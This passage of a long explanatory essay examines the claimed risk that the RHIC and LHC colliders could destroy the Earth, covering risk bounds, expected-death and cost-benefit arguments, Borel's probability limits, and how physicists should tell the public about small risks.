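De Rújula's reply that the multiplication was "absurd" may have come from considering the risk to one person at a time. Kent notes that 2 in 100 million is roughly a typical American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and few Americans worry about that. For each person, the collider would add almost nothing to the dangers of life. But a government decides for everybody at once. If a factory's fumes gave each of 6 billion people a separate 1 in 50 million chance of dying, about 120 would die, and no regulator would call that calculation absurd. A collider would kill either everyone or no one, so the death toll would never actually be 120. It is hard to see why that should make the risk more acceptable, since nobody would be left to recover from the disaster.

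The last choice is how many expected deaths to tolerate. Kent argues that a risk is negligible only if the expected number is well below one, which requires an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole experiment. He guesses that most people would set the limit for an acceptable but not negligible risk somewhere below ten expected deaths. He is sure that RHIC would not have got permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

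The Brookhaven committee's figures look worse by this measure. Its most cautious upper bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of its report, the committee put this bound at about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number, and suspected the committee had simply been confused.

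### How small is small enough

Kent next compared the ceilings with a rule already in force. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year. The rule protects the people most exposed, and Kent assumes a typical accident would kill about five of them. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing five people gives 0.000005 expected deaths a year. If 6 billion lives are at stake, the yearly chance has to be below about 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, to keep expected deaths within that limit.

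This step depends on the value judgements that a society should treat expected deaths from nuclear waste and from physics experiments alike, and that the waste rule sets the right standard. A reader could accept the comparison but decide that the waste rule is too strict.

Kent then included the people who would never be born. His count of 10¹⁷ lives is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so the ceiling drops by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. This figure depends on a guess that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the planet, and a judgement that a future life counts as much as a present one. Kent sees no good reason to prefer an unknown contemporary to an unknown successor, and he notes that the radiation board's guidelines also give future people at least equal protection.

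That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the guidelines protect people who will exist from being poisoned, whereas destroying the Earth would prevent future people from existing at all. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would be harmed. He instead asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Readers who answer no need not demand a risk below 10⁻¹⁵.

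Calogero based a much looser limit on the rate of asteroid impacts. An asteroid ten kilometres across, big enough to wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. He thought any man-made risk of total catastrophe should be perhaps ten, a thousand or ten thousand times smaller. He would therefore probably recommend a worthwhile experiment, given a reliable guarantee that the risk was below one in a trillion a year. That is a thousand times the limit from Kent's radiation comparison, and ten billion times Kent's limit with future lives included.

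Kent rejects the comparison with asteroids, though he says that many thoughtful people accept it and that officials at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed it. He writes that everyone alive will probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing to natural deaths. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, in which case their danger is a reason to build defences.

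The point about larger dangers is stronger as advice on where to spend money and attention. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Posner's book on catastrophes, puts the expected toll from all asteroid impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year. RHIC's ceiling of 120 expected deaths works out to 12 a year. An article from the American Economic Association recommends that governments weigh all potential catastrophes together, because the usual practice of analysing each one separately can mislead them. Someone worried about human survival might therefore work on asteroids first, but that doesn't make the collider's risk acceptable.

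No published ceiling for RHIC met any of these limits. The lowest, based on the committee's least cautious assumptions, was 2 in 100 billion over ten years. That is 2 in a trillion a year, which just misses even Calogero's standard. Kent does not conclude that RHIC was dangerous. He allows that the ceilings and the theoretical arguments against strangelets might together form a compelling case, but says somebody would have to make that case carefully, because the ceilings themselves depend on theory.

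### What reassurance costs

Calogero was not seriously worried about RHIC, because he trusted the experts who said there was no danger. But he was disturbed by their lack of candour and by how little work they had done on quantifying the risk. He wondered how much money had gone into assessing the danger compared with building the machine, and said he would be puzzled if the share was less than a few per cent.

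He understood the temptation to reassure. He wrote that scientific papers usually avoid flat statements, but that only flat statements can calm people's fears of an extreme danger. He was even willing to let a laboratory's public-relations staff play up its results and play down its dangers to some extent, but he thought scientists must never obscure anything in a scientific analysis. By this standard, a chief scientific officer probably should not say "zero", even if a press officer might get away with it.

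Calogero gave two reasons for scientists to be candid about small risks. Scientists who mute their disagreements to avoid alarming people make more mistakes, as happened when military secrecy suppressed debate about the effects of radiation. And once the public suspects that scientists aren't being fully truthful, it will stop believing them, with good reason. Demagogues and charlatans will then have more influence over decisions that need expert advice. All scientists lose credibility when this happens, including those who were candid.

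Calogero blamed journals as well as authors. *Nature* had rejected the CERN theorists' paper for being of too little general interest, and then printed Glashow and Wilson's comforting commentary on the subject. To him this looked like an attempt to manage public opinion.

Kent made a similar complaint about Brookhaven. After he criticized the committee's first report, its members removed their reassuring descriptions of the upper limits on the risk and based their case on theory. Kent thought this was scientifically adequate. But as he understood it, the American government had allowed RHIC to start partly because of the first version, and he knew of no effort by the laboratory to seek permission again or to tell the press that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original report.

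Neither man measured trust, so their warning about its loss is a prediction. In the Brookhaven episode, physicists withdrew reassurances that had already reached the public, but probably few people outside physics noticed. The episode is better evidence for the narrower claim that scientists who want to reassure people may misjudge their own figures.

Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. He also wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. Calogero asked who should decide when an American machine puts the whole planet at risk but most people have no vote in America. He did not want to leave the decision to a crowd that finds tiny probabilities hard to grasp, and he hoped scientists would remain the main influence on it. But he noticed that some particle physicists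 who wanted the public to leave decisions about colliders to them were unwilling to leave decisions about gene manipulation to biologists.

### Posner's balance sheet

Posner went furthest in proposing to take the decision away from physicists. *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, argues that scientists cannot be left to design the necessary measures and that law and the social sciences have a crucial role. He suggested that Congress consider creating a federal board to review research in fields such as high-energy physics and forbid any project that posed an "undue risk to human survival".

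He also wanted the benefits discussed. Physicists often admit that their experiments bring no financial return. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Posner observes that this admission helps their case, because "it stumps people who want to argue that the costs exceed the benefits". Critics can't show that the costs are greater when the benefits have no price.

One objection to Kent is that he counts deaths but gives no figure for what the physics is worth. He has a partial answer, because people asked whether they would have allowed RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people already know that it would also advance physics, and he thinks they would still refuse. Posner answers the objection more directly by putting a price on both the deaths and the physics.

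Parson sets out Posner's cost-benefit calculation for RHIC. Posner valued the benefits at $250 million a year for ten years, which leaves a gain of about $400 million in present value after subtracting the machine's cost of $1.7 billion. He valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling them to include future lives, and valuing each at $50,000. With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss over ten years is about $500 million, so the project has a net expected loss of about $100 million.

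All of these numbers are open to dispute. Posner called his figures for the cost and the probability "arbitrary", according to *Risky Business*, Slate's review of his book. He had cut the usual value of a life about a hundredfold because the probability was so small, and Parson finds none of his reasons for this persuasive. Parson also shows how easily the answer changes. If the chance is 1 in 500 million a year, the CERN theorists' upper limit, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is worth building. If the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, it is not worth building even if it is perfectly safe.

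The method works better when there are records to draw on. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, applied it to tsunamis by comparing the yearly cost of each protection with the expected yearly losses. Sirens and better emergency services would probably be worth the cost, but moving people away from the coast mostly would not, except in the most vulnerable places or where the land has little value.

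### Numbers that look firmer than they are

Parson traces Posner's 1 in 10 million to a point that Posner picked between the two safety teams' upper limits. Posner had thus turned those limits into a working probability, much as the BBC later did, though no physicist had made that estimate. After reading the book, a columnist for The Harvard Crimson reported, half in jest, losing several nights' sleep over the "600 innocent souls" whom a strangelet would swallow. The columnist's number is 6 billion multiplied by 1 in 10 million. Harvard's experimental physicists unanimously told the columnist that the figure was wrong, and the director of their laboratory did not believe that any accelerator posed such a risk.

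So a published upper bound can mislead a federal judge as well as a student. Kent's answer is to label the bound correctly, and he devotes a section of his paper to the difference between a bound and an estimate. That helps careful readers, but many people will still read his phrase "expected deaths" as a forecast, even though the number comes from an upper bound.

A number can also give a false impression of precision. The Brookhaven committee's ceilings ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, a factor of half a million, depending on what it assumed about strangelets. Kent doubted that such figures could mean much unless somebody also said how confident they were in the assumptions. Multiplying an invented probability by a large enough loss can also justify almost anything. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, compared Posner's approach to a parody in which a satirist multiplies an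 enormous loss by the tiny chance that moon men will attack, and concludes that the only rational course is to blow up the Moon first.

Scientists can use numbers without pretending to know the probability of a disaster by calculating how likely it would have to be to change the decision. On Posner's other figures, RHIC breaks even at a yearly chance of disaster of about 1 in 13 million. Parson estimates that a more conventional value of life would make the loss 40 to 100 times larger, which moves the break-even point to between 1 in 500 million and 1 in 1.3 billion. The CERN theorists' ceiling of 1 in 500 million would then no longer be clearly low enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life, which physicists have no special authority to set.

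Parson doubts that such calculations will ever settle the matter, because the only apparent way to limit the risk is to close or sharply restrict a field of research. He expects people to decide based on whether they value prudence or the bold pursuit of knowledge, and to produce the figures afterwards. But he sees value in the exercise because it makes people ask what a collider is worth to society, and supports the principle that publicly funded research that puts the public at risk should be accountable to the public.

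## The case for saying what has been ruled out and how firmly

Telling people that the risk is "zero" gives them physicists' conclusion but not the reason for it. A calculated figure such as "at most 1 in 50 million" can be misread, even by a federal judge. Other scientists prefer to give a plain answer, the reason for it, and what would have to be wrong for that reason to fail. This lets them avoid claiming certainty without having to put a number on their doubts.

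### The universe and the pasta sauce

On 21 September 2008, eleven days after the LHC's first beam, the physicist Sean Carroll posted a reply to worried people that comes close to this. In the first part, he told those who had heard about the black holes and were asking in good faith that there is "nothing the LHC will do that the Universe hasn't previously done", many times over. He thought this was better, and "punchier", than saying that the LHC would probably not make a black hole and that, according to known physics, any such hole would evaporate.

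Anyone can see that the Moon is still there, but nobody has ever observed a black hole evaporating, so listeners would have to trust theorists about that. Carroll also addressed a known gap in the cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. He answered that very dense stars would have trapped even the fast ones, yet astronomers still see plenty of these stars.

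The second part addressed people who ask why we should take the risk when nobody can be perfectly sure. Carroll asked them to imagine taking a jar of tomato sauce from the fridge. No careful scientist can rule out that it contains a mutated germ that will kill everyone on Earth within two weeks. The chance is "not strictly, absolutely zero", the consequences would be terrible, and the sauce is only a small pleasure. People open the jar anyway, because science never proves anything beyond all possible doubt and life is full of such risks.

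One reader, KenF, objected that someone who had the only jar on Earth that might contain the germ might choose not to open it. Another, TimG, replied that there was no basis for suspecting any jar, or any collider. KenF's objection still exposed a weakness in the analogy, because people trust tomato sauce partly from having opened billions of jars without the world ending, whereas nobody had run the LHC before. The cosmic-ray argument addresses this. If it is sound, nature has already produced a vast number of similar collisions without catastrophe.

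The sauce example therefore works only for someone who has accepted the first part of the reply. Without that part, the example is no better than Arkani-Hamed's dragons, because it answers a specific fear with a general remark about uncertainty.

### Giving people something to judge

The general case for this kind of answer comes from research on how to present evidence. In 2020 the writer Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues published "Five rules for evidence communication" in *Nature*. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarize the rules:

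- Inform people and do not try to persuade them.
- Offer balance, but not false balance.
- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Inoculate against misinformation, by correcting likely misunderstandings in advance.

A physicist discussing a collider could follow the second rule without giving the critics' theories the same weight as the evidence against them. The last rule would require anyone who publishes a risk bound to warn that it is not a risk estimate.

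The first rule is the hardest for a laboratory to follow. A speaker who wants to persuade will naturally leave out whatever weakens the case. Informing people means helping them understand the evidence, even if they end up disagreeing with the speaker. Kerr and colleagues admit that many professional communicators find this idea surprising. The Swiss research magazine Horizons contrasts the five rules with the usual advice to wrap results in a good story with catchy graphics, without worrying whether every detail is correct. Spiegelhalter's group agrees that such techniques work but considers them dangerous.

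Blastland and his colleagues wrote the rules for people making a choice, such as patients considering a treatment. CERN's neighbours were not choosing whether to switch on the LHC, but they did have to decide whether to believe the news channels and whether to keep supporting a publicly funded laboratory. The BBC had also asked its audience to vote.

Most people cannot check a calculation about dense stars, so they have to judge the person who reports it. The philosopher O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues for "trustworthiness before trust". Trust is the audience's response, and a speaker cannot simply produce it. The audience has to judge whether the speaker is competent, reliable and honest. A speaker who says only "zero" gives them little to base that judgment on. One who gives a reason, and can say what would undermine it, has at least shown some competence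 and risked somebody finding a mistake.

*Informed decisions about public health and social measures*, an article on lessons from the COVID-19 pandemic, adds that people should not rely on expert advice without knowing its basis, because experts often disagree and may have conflicts of interest. Experts on collider risk did disagree and have conflicts of interest, at least to some extent. In two British trials, Kerr and colleagues found that texts following the five rules were trusted at least as much as persuasive ones, but the texts were about vaccines and nuclear power, not global catastrophe.

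### When a probability is as good as zero

Scientists who say that something has been ruled out need to explain what they mean, since they rarely mean that it is logically impossible. The French mathematician Émile Borel (1929) offered a useful definition in *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes*, a lecture to other mathematicians. He took up the physicist James Jeans's example of a pan of water turning to ice on a fire, which physics cannot strictly exclude. Borel compared the chance of this to the chance that millions of monkeys, hitting typewriter keys at random, would reproduce every book in all the world's libraries. He said that neither event is absolutely impossible, but that people must act as if both were.

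How small a probability must be to count as negligible depends on how many chances the event has to happen. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of probability theory by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, gives the limits that Borel settled on in 1939: 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale.

*Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used* (2014), a creationist blog post, reproduces John Stockwell's explanation of where these limits came from but disputes his conclusions. The human limit came from traffic deaths in Paris, a danger that people accept whenever they go out. The terrestrial limit is a billion times lower, to account for the world's population. For the cosmic limit, Borel multiplied about 10⁹ observable stars by 10²⁰ possible human observations of them, which gives 10²⁹ opportunities for an event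 to occur. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would have only a 10⁻²¹ chance of occurring even once in that many opportunities.

The chance of Engelen's pen falling through the table is far below all these limits, so Borel would have let him call it impossible for every practical purpose. The CERN theorists' ceiling for RHIC, 2 in 100 million over ten years, is below Borel's human limit but 20 million times above his terrestrial one, which seems more suitable for a danger to the whole Earth. Kent also arrived at about 10⁻¹⁵, per year of running, by applying the British rule for nuclear waste. The figures agree partly because he and Borel both started with a risk of one in a million and scaled it down for a population of billions.

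Borel's limits are easy to misuse. Some opponents of evolution have cited 10⁻⁵⁰ as the probability below which an event is literally impossible, and have argued that life could not have arisen by chance. Thomas Robson, in the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism and Pseudomathematics* (2000), points out that if a computer generates 100 random digits, whatever sequence appears had a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Some sequence has to appear, so events this improbable happen all the time. But nobody can reasonably expect the computer to produce a particular sequence that somebody named beforehand. People have named the destruction of the Earth beforehand, so Borel's rule could apply to it.

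Nobody knows the probability of a collider catastrophe. Borel could work out the monkeys' chances because he had specified how they typed. A calculation about the real world may start from the wrong assumptions, and then a tiny result means very little. The statistician David Hand mentions financial crashes that, according to the calculations, should not have been expected in 20 billion years. This is an example of argument failure, in which an error in an argument leaves its conclusion unsupported. For a collider, "how firmly" therefore has to describe both how small the calculated probability is and how well the safety argument has stood up to checking.

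Borel's advice is compatible with Cromwell's rule because it concerns how people should act, not what they should believe. A physicist can treat a catastrophe as impossible when deciding whether to run a collider and still look into a new theory in which it could happen.

### Three answers to a worried neighbour

Suppose that in 1999 someone living near Brookhaven asked a physicist, "Could your new machine destroy the Earth?" The three answers below are invented for comparison. They concern RHIC because physicists have never published a figure for the LHC.

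| Approach | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Say zero | "No. There is no risk." |
| Give a number | "Almost certainly not. The survival of the stars shows that the chance is at most 1 in 50 million over ten years, and it may be zero." |
| Say what has been ruled out | "No. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions like these for billions of years, and the Moon and the stars are still there. We would be wrong only if ours differed from nature's in some dangerous way. We have looked hard for such a difference, and the ones we found do not change the answer." |

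When a physicist tells a neighbour "There is no risk," the neighbour learns that the physicist isn't worried, and newspapers can't easily twist the statement. But it gives no reason, so the neighbour can't tell whether it is a careful conclusion or a line from the press office. If a new theory later suggests a new danger, as happened with black holes in 2001, the physicist will have to withdraw the assurance.

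The answer with a number gives the neighbour something to compare with other dangers, and lets someone like Kent ask whether the ceiling is low enough. But it leaves out the assumptions behind the ceiling and the theoretical reasons for thinking the true risk is far lower. It also depends on the listener remembering the words "at most". *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* identifies a similar problem in public health, listing "upper-bound reporting" among the misleading techniques that health officials should avoid.

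The longest answer gives the neighbour a verdict, a reason and a way to argue back, for example by asking what differences the physicists found. But it leaves out how much doubt remains, and "looked hard" could mean an afternoon of work or several years.

### Short headlines and loose caveats

The longest answer takes about twenty seconds to say aloud, which is too long for a headline or a television clip. When Kerr and colleagues rewrote a British health-service text about vaccines to follow the five rules, it grew from 289 words to 542. Putting the verdict first helps, because an editor who cuts everything else still has a correct "No". The main reason can also be short, as in Carroll's sentence about the universe. But the condition gets lost, and the public then hears something very close to "zero".

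A journalist may also do the opposite and print only the condition. *Physicists admit they could be wrong about doomsday* would be an accurate headline for the answer above. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) observes that many experts keep quiet about uncertainty because they fear how people will react. The coverage of RHIC gives them some reason to do so. In the *Sunday Times*, the words "but I could not prove it" were enough to make John Nelson sound uneasy.

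That caveat was unusually easy to exploit because it was so general. Nobody can prove that a jar of sauce is safe either, so readers learned nothing about colliders from it. A specific condition at least points readers to something that physicists can check. Silence in public would not have kept the caveats out of the newspapers. Lueptow found the phrase "no risk of any significance" in a technical paper, and a laboratory that says "zero" to the press will still have such phrases in its papers unless it censors its scientists.

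A laboratory that gives a reason must also keep its other statements consistent with it. One of Carroll's readers, Thor, noted that television programmes kept promising a new Big Bang and particles that had not existed since the first one. Viewers who believed this had no reason to accept that nature makes such collisions all the time. Thor also saw why the exaggeration was tempting, since an expensive machine is hard to justify if it repeats what happens in space for free. The honest but less exciting justification is that a collider makes its collisions repeatedly inside a detector, while cosmic rays collide wherever they happen to.

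The reasons for ruling out a risk can also change. Steve, a reader from Brisbane, complained that Giddings and Mangano had published their study of dense stars only when the LHC was nearly finished, and thought this showed the critics had a point. Another reader replied that CERN had commissioned more work only because an internet campaign had frightened people. Whatever the motive, Carroll's reply would have been weaker in 2007, when Engelen spoke to *The New Yorker*. An official following the five rules then would have had to say that, for slow black holes, the case relied more on theory. That would have been awkward, but people could later have taken the new study as good news instead of wondering, after hearing "zero", why anyone had needed it.

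### Who decides what is negligible

Somebody has to choose limits like Borel's, even though they look mathematical. In a 1930 article quoted in *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation* (2021), he reserved "rigorously equal to zero" for probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Nine years later, he set the limit for the whole cosmos at 10⁻⁵⁰. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon was much less demanding, and counted anything with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as "morally certain", meaning certain enough to act on. Brookhaven's first report gave an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 for the probability of destroying the Earth, so by Buffon's standard the laboratory could have called the danger morally impossible.

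Jacob Bernoulli brought the idea of moral certainty into probability theory in 1713. In a passage quoted in *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016), he suggested that it would be useful if the authorities set fixed limits for moral certainty. He evidently did not think that mathematicians could calculate those limits.

A physicist who calls a danger "practically excluded" can hide the decision to disregard the remaining doubt as easily as one who says "zero". The German constitutional court used much the same phrase but told citizens that they had to bear the remaining doubt, and people can openly disagree with that decision. A laboratory could be equally frank by saying what it has ruled out, which doubts remain, and who decided they were too small to matter. Kent would still want to know how small, because a doubt that seems negligible to someone thinking about the next ten years may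 not seem so to someone counting a billion years of future lives.

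## Whether the safety arguments support the word zero

Physicists had different evidence against each imagined disaster. They had good theoretical reasons for confidence that strangelets would not cause one, backed by observations that leave gaps. They changed their main argument against a black hole disaster twice in nine years, and the final version was much stronger.

### What a dangerous strangelet would need

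Jaffe and colleagues, the committee that Brookhaven appointed in 1999, listed four conditions that would all have to hold before strangelets could threaten the Earth:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, even without the crushing pressure inside a neutron star.
- Very small lumps of it also last long enough to do harm, because a collider could make only very small ones.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
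- The most stable form of the lump has a negative electric charge.

The committee thought each of these conditions unlikely. Nobody had found stable strange matter, despite vigorous searches. Small lumps of it have a large surface for their size, and forming a surface takes energy, so they should fall apart more easily than big ones. Theory and data from less powerful accelerators suggested that violent collisions are unlikely to produce such lumps. An equal mixture of up, down and strange quarks would have no charge, but strange quarks are heavier and therefore scarcer, which should leave the lump slightly positive.

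The charge matters because ordinary nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet. The strangelet would collect electrons and remain in the laboratory wall like the nucleus of an unusual atom. The committee calculated that one such strangelet would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ per second. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb part of it, briefly becoming positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. The committee knew of "no barrier" to this growth.

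Kent found an exception to the rule that positively charged strangelets are harmless. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he points out that gravity inside the Sun would overcome the electrical repulsion between a strangelet and nuclei. Someone would have to send the strangelet there, but he notes that used detector parts are more likely than most objects to end up on a space probe.

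*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a one-sentence summary of the chain of conditions, in which the existence of strangelets is "conceivable", reasonably stable lumps are "unlikely" and their production at RHIC is "exceedingly unlikely". These conditions are not independent, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. According to the committee, stronger forces between quarks would push the charge towards negative but would also tend to break the matter apart, so a strangelet is unlikely to be both negative and stable. But theorists cannot reliably calculate how quarks behave at these densities, and a single mistake about that could undermine several of the safety arguments at once.

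### What the Moon can rule out

The committee did not want to rely on theory alone, so it looked for similar collisions that already happen in nature. The Moon has no atmosphere and its soil contains iron, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei on its surface. About 2 × 10²² of these collisions have occurred at energies like RHIC's in five billion years. RHIC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years.

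Cosmic-ray collisions are an imperfect guide to RHIC because their products move much faster. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so whatever they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, and the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up against other nuclei before it could stop and start growing. To allow for this, the committee assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC.

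That leaves the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ RHIC collisions. If each had a probability p of producing a dangerous survivor, the Moon should have had about 2 × 10¹⁶ × p of them. The Moon is still there, so this number is presumably less than one, and the ceiling for ten years of RHIC is

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

At the 95% standard of the urn example, the ceiling would be about three times higher. The result depends heavily on which collisions count as a fair substitute for gold-on-gold collisions at RHIC. The committee tried four substitutes, and it improved its calculation between the first and revised versions of its report.

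| Collisions on the Moon that count as equivalent | Ceiling for ten years, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven machine | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at the older machine's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | none | none |

The committee took the lowest upper limit on the risk most seriously, because it believed that gentler collisions were more likely to make strangelets and that iron was heavy enough to substitute for gold. Both beliefs are reasonable but theoretical, and the collisions most like RHIC's are too rare on the Moon to set any limit. Kent complained that the committee mentioned this in its analysis but neglected it in its conclusions.

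After Kent's criticism, the committee stopped claiming a "comfortable margin of error" for the second and third ceilings in the table. To its credit, it did so even though both ceilings had become ten times lower. In the new text, it conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

### What exploding stars add

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had noticed the problem with fast strangelets first. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they addressed it by considering collisions in space between two cosmic rays. Two heavy nuclei with nearly equal energies occasionally meet almost head-on, as in a collider, and a strangelet from such a collision would be slow enough to survive.

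Magnetic fields would keep the strangelet near its birthplace, and thin hydrogen gas would bring it to rest within about five million years. Over the galaxy's ten-billion-year history, such strangelets would build up in the gas from which stars form. The theorists estimated that an average star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p of them, where p is again the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. One is enough to convert a star, and the energy released would make the event look like a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.

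A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If strangelets had been destroying them steadily for ten billion years, the rate would be

25 billion × 10¹⁶ p ÷ 10 billion years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ p stars a year.

Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and they understand these well enough that strangelets could hardly be causing half as many explosions again. That allows at most 0.0025 extra explosions a year, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years, the 1 in 50 million that the BBC later reported. For a very slow conversion, which would not look like an explosion, harsher assumptions gave an upper limit a hundred times higher.

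Their statement that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" does not follow from their calculation. The calculation limits the risk to at most 2 in a billion per year, and that limit adds up to one over 500 million years. As Kent observes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, this result is consistent with a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth at some point in that period.

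He also found ways the ceiling could fail. A strangelet might last long enough to stop in a laboratory wall and start growing, but decay during the millions of years before a star forms around it. It might become harmless in interstellar gas by absorbing hydrogen, the gas's main ingredient, but grow among the heavier nuclei on Earth. Or it might break up more easily than the theorists assumed when they set the limit for survival at a tenth of the speed of light. If the true limit were a hundredth, their formula would give a ceiling a thousand times higher, 2 in 100,000.

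The committee accepted that a short-lived strangelet could get around the evidence from stars but called the idea "highly contrived". It had already called the behaviour needed to get around the evidence from the Moon "bizarre". It also noted that inventing a way around an upper limit on the risk does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

The committee thought Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had been too cautious. By letting iron stand in for gold and counting collisions at lower energies, it concluded that the same evidence from stars put the risk over RHIC's lifetime below 10⁻²¹. Kent discussed 2 in 100 billion as the committee's least conservative figure, but that was only the lowest upper bound it derived from the Moon. A reader who doubts that iron can stand in for gold, however, will not accept 10⁻²¹ either. Depending on such judgements, the published upper bounds for RHIC differ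 by a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

The evidence from stars is weaker for the LHC because its lead nuclei would collide at about thirty times RHIC's energy, and equally energetic cosmic rays are much rarer. The three theorists calculated that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000. Multiplying their upper limit on the risk for RHIC by that factor gives a limit of roughly 1 in 1,000 for ten years, a figure they did not print. They suggested improving the limits or relying more on theory. If iron is as good as lead at making strangelets, the margin grows by a factor of about 10¹¹.

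By 2008, Ellis and colleagues could use data from RHIC to make a better argument than another upper limit on the risk. RHIC's detectors had counted particles containing strange quarks, and the numbers agreed with a simple model in which a collision behaves like a hot gas. In that model, collisions at higher energy leave fewer of the protons and neutrons from which a strangelet could form. The LHC, which runs at higher energy than RHIC, should therefore be less likely to make strangelets. This argument is still theoretical, but experiments had tested the model it relies on.

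### Black holes, from "a pipe dream" to the stars

In 1999 the Brookhaven committee dismissed the risk of black holes with a short calculation. Even if all the energy of a RHIC collision were squeezed into the smallest plausible space, it found, gravity would be too weak to form one by a factor of about 10²². A second measure, for quantum effects of gravity, fell short by a factor of 10³⁴. More powerful machines would come closer, but the committee called it "a pipe dream" to get anywhere near the threshold in the foreseeable future.

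The arithmetic was right for the ordinary theory of gravity. But the theorists who reopened the question in 2001 assumed extra dimensions of space, which can make gravity far stronger at very short distances. Johnson calls the 1999 assurance "substantially mistaken". His criticism is fair for its forecast about future machines, but its conclusion about RHIC still holds, because collisions between individual particles there had too little energy even under the new theories.

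CERN's 2003 study relied on a different argument, that any such black hole would evaporate at once. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, pairs of particles constantly appear at the edge of a black hole, and the hole loses energy when one particle falls in and the other escapes. A hole small enough for the LHC to make should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But in 2004, a pioneer of this theory questioned whether black holes evaporate.

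CERN then stopped relying on Hawking radiation alone. Johnson writes that it stopped relying on the argument altogether, but Ellis and colleagues still put it forward in 2008, while admitting that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect the radiation. They also gave a simpler reason to expect a black hole to decay quickly. If two particles can combine into a black hole, quantum theory allows the hole to turn back into such particles, so it "cannot be completely black".

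Even if all of this is wrong and the holes are stable, the cosmic-ray argument should settle the matter, because cosmic rays have already caused so many of the same collisions. Ellis and colleagues calculate that the Earth has undergone the equivalent of a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

But the products of these collisions move fast, which causes the same difficulty as with strangelets on the Moon. According to Giddings and Mangano, a black hole with an electric charge would lose speed by pulling on the atoms it passed. The Earth could stop one of moderate mass, and the Sun could stop any that the LHC might make. The survival of both bodies therefore resolves the concern about charged holes. A neutral hole would interact only through gravity and would typically hit about one particle while crossing the Earth. It would pass through the Earth or the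 Sun with almost no loss of speed.

Carroll mentioned this gap in his reply. It exists because a collider's black holes might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano doubted that a black hole could be both stable and neutral, because losing its charge depends on much the same physics as evaporation. Evaporation would have to fail while the loss of charge still worked, and they knew of no consistent theory in which that happens. They nevertheless assumed that such a hole could exist and examined how fast it would grow.

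How fast a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow depends on the distance below which gravity becomes abnormally strong. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, roughly the width of a hundred atoms, the Sun would burn out before the hole consumed the planet. If the distance is larger, the hole might consume the planet much sooner. In one version, with six dimensions including time, this could take only tens of thousands of years.

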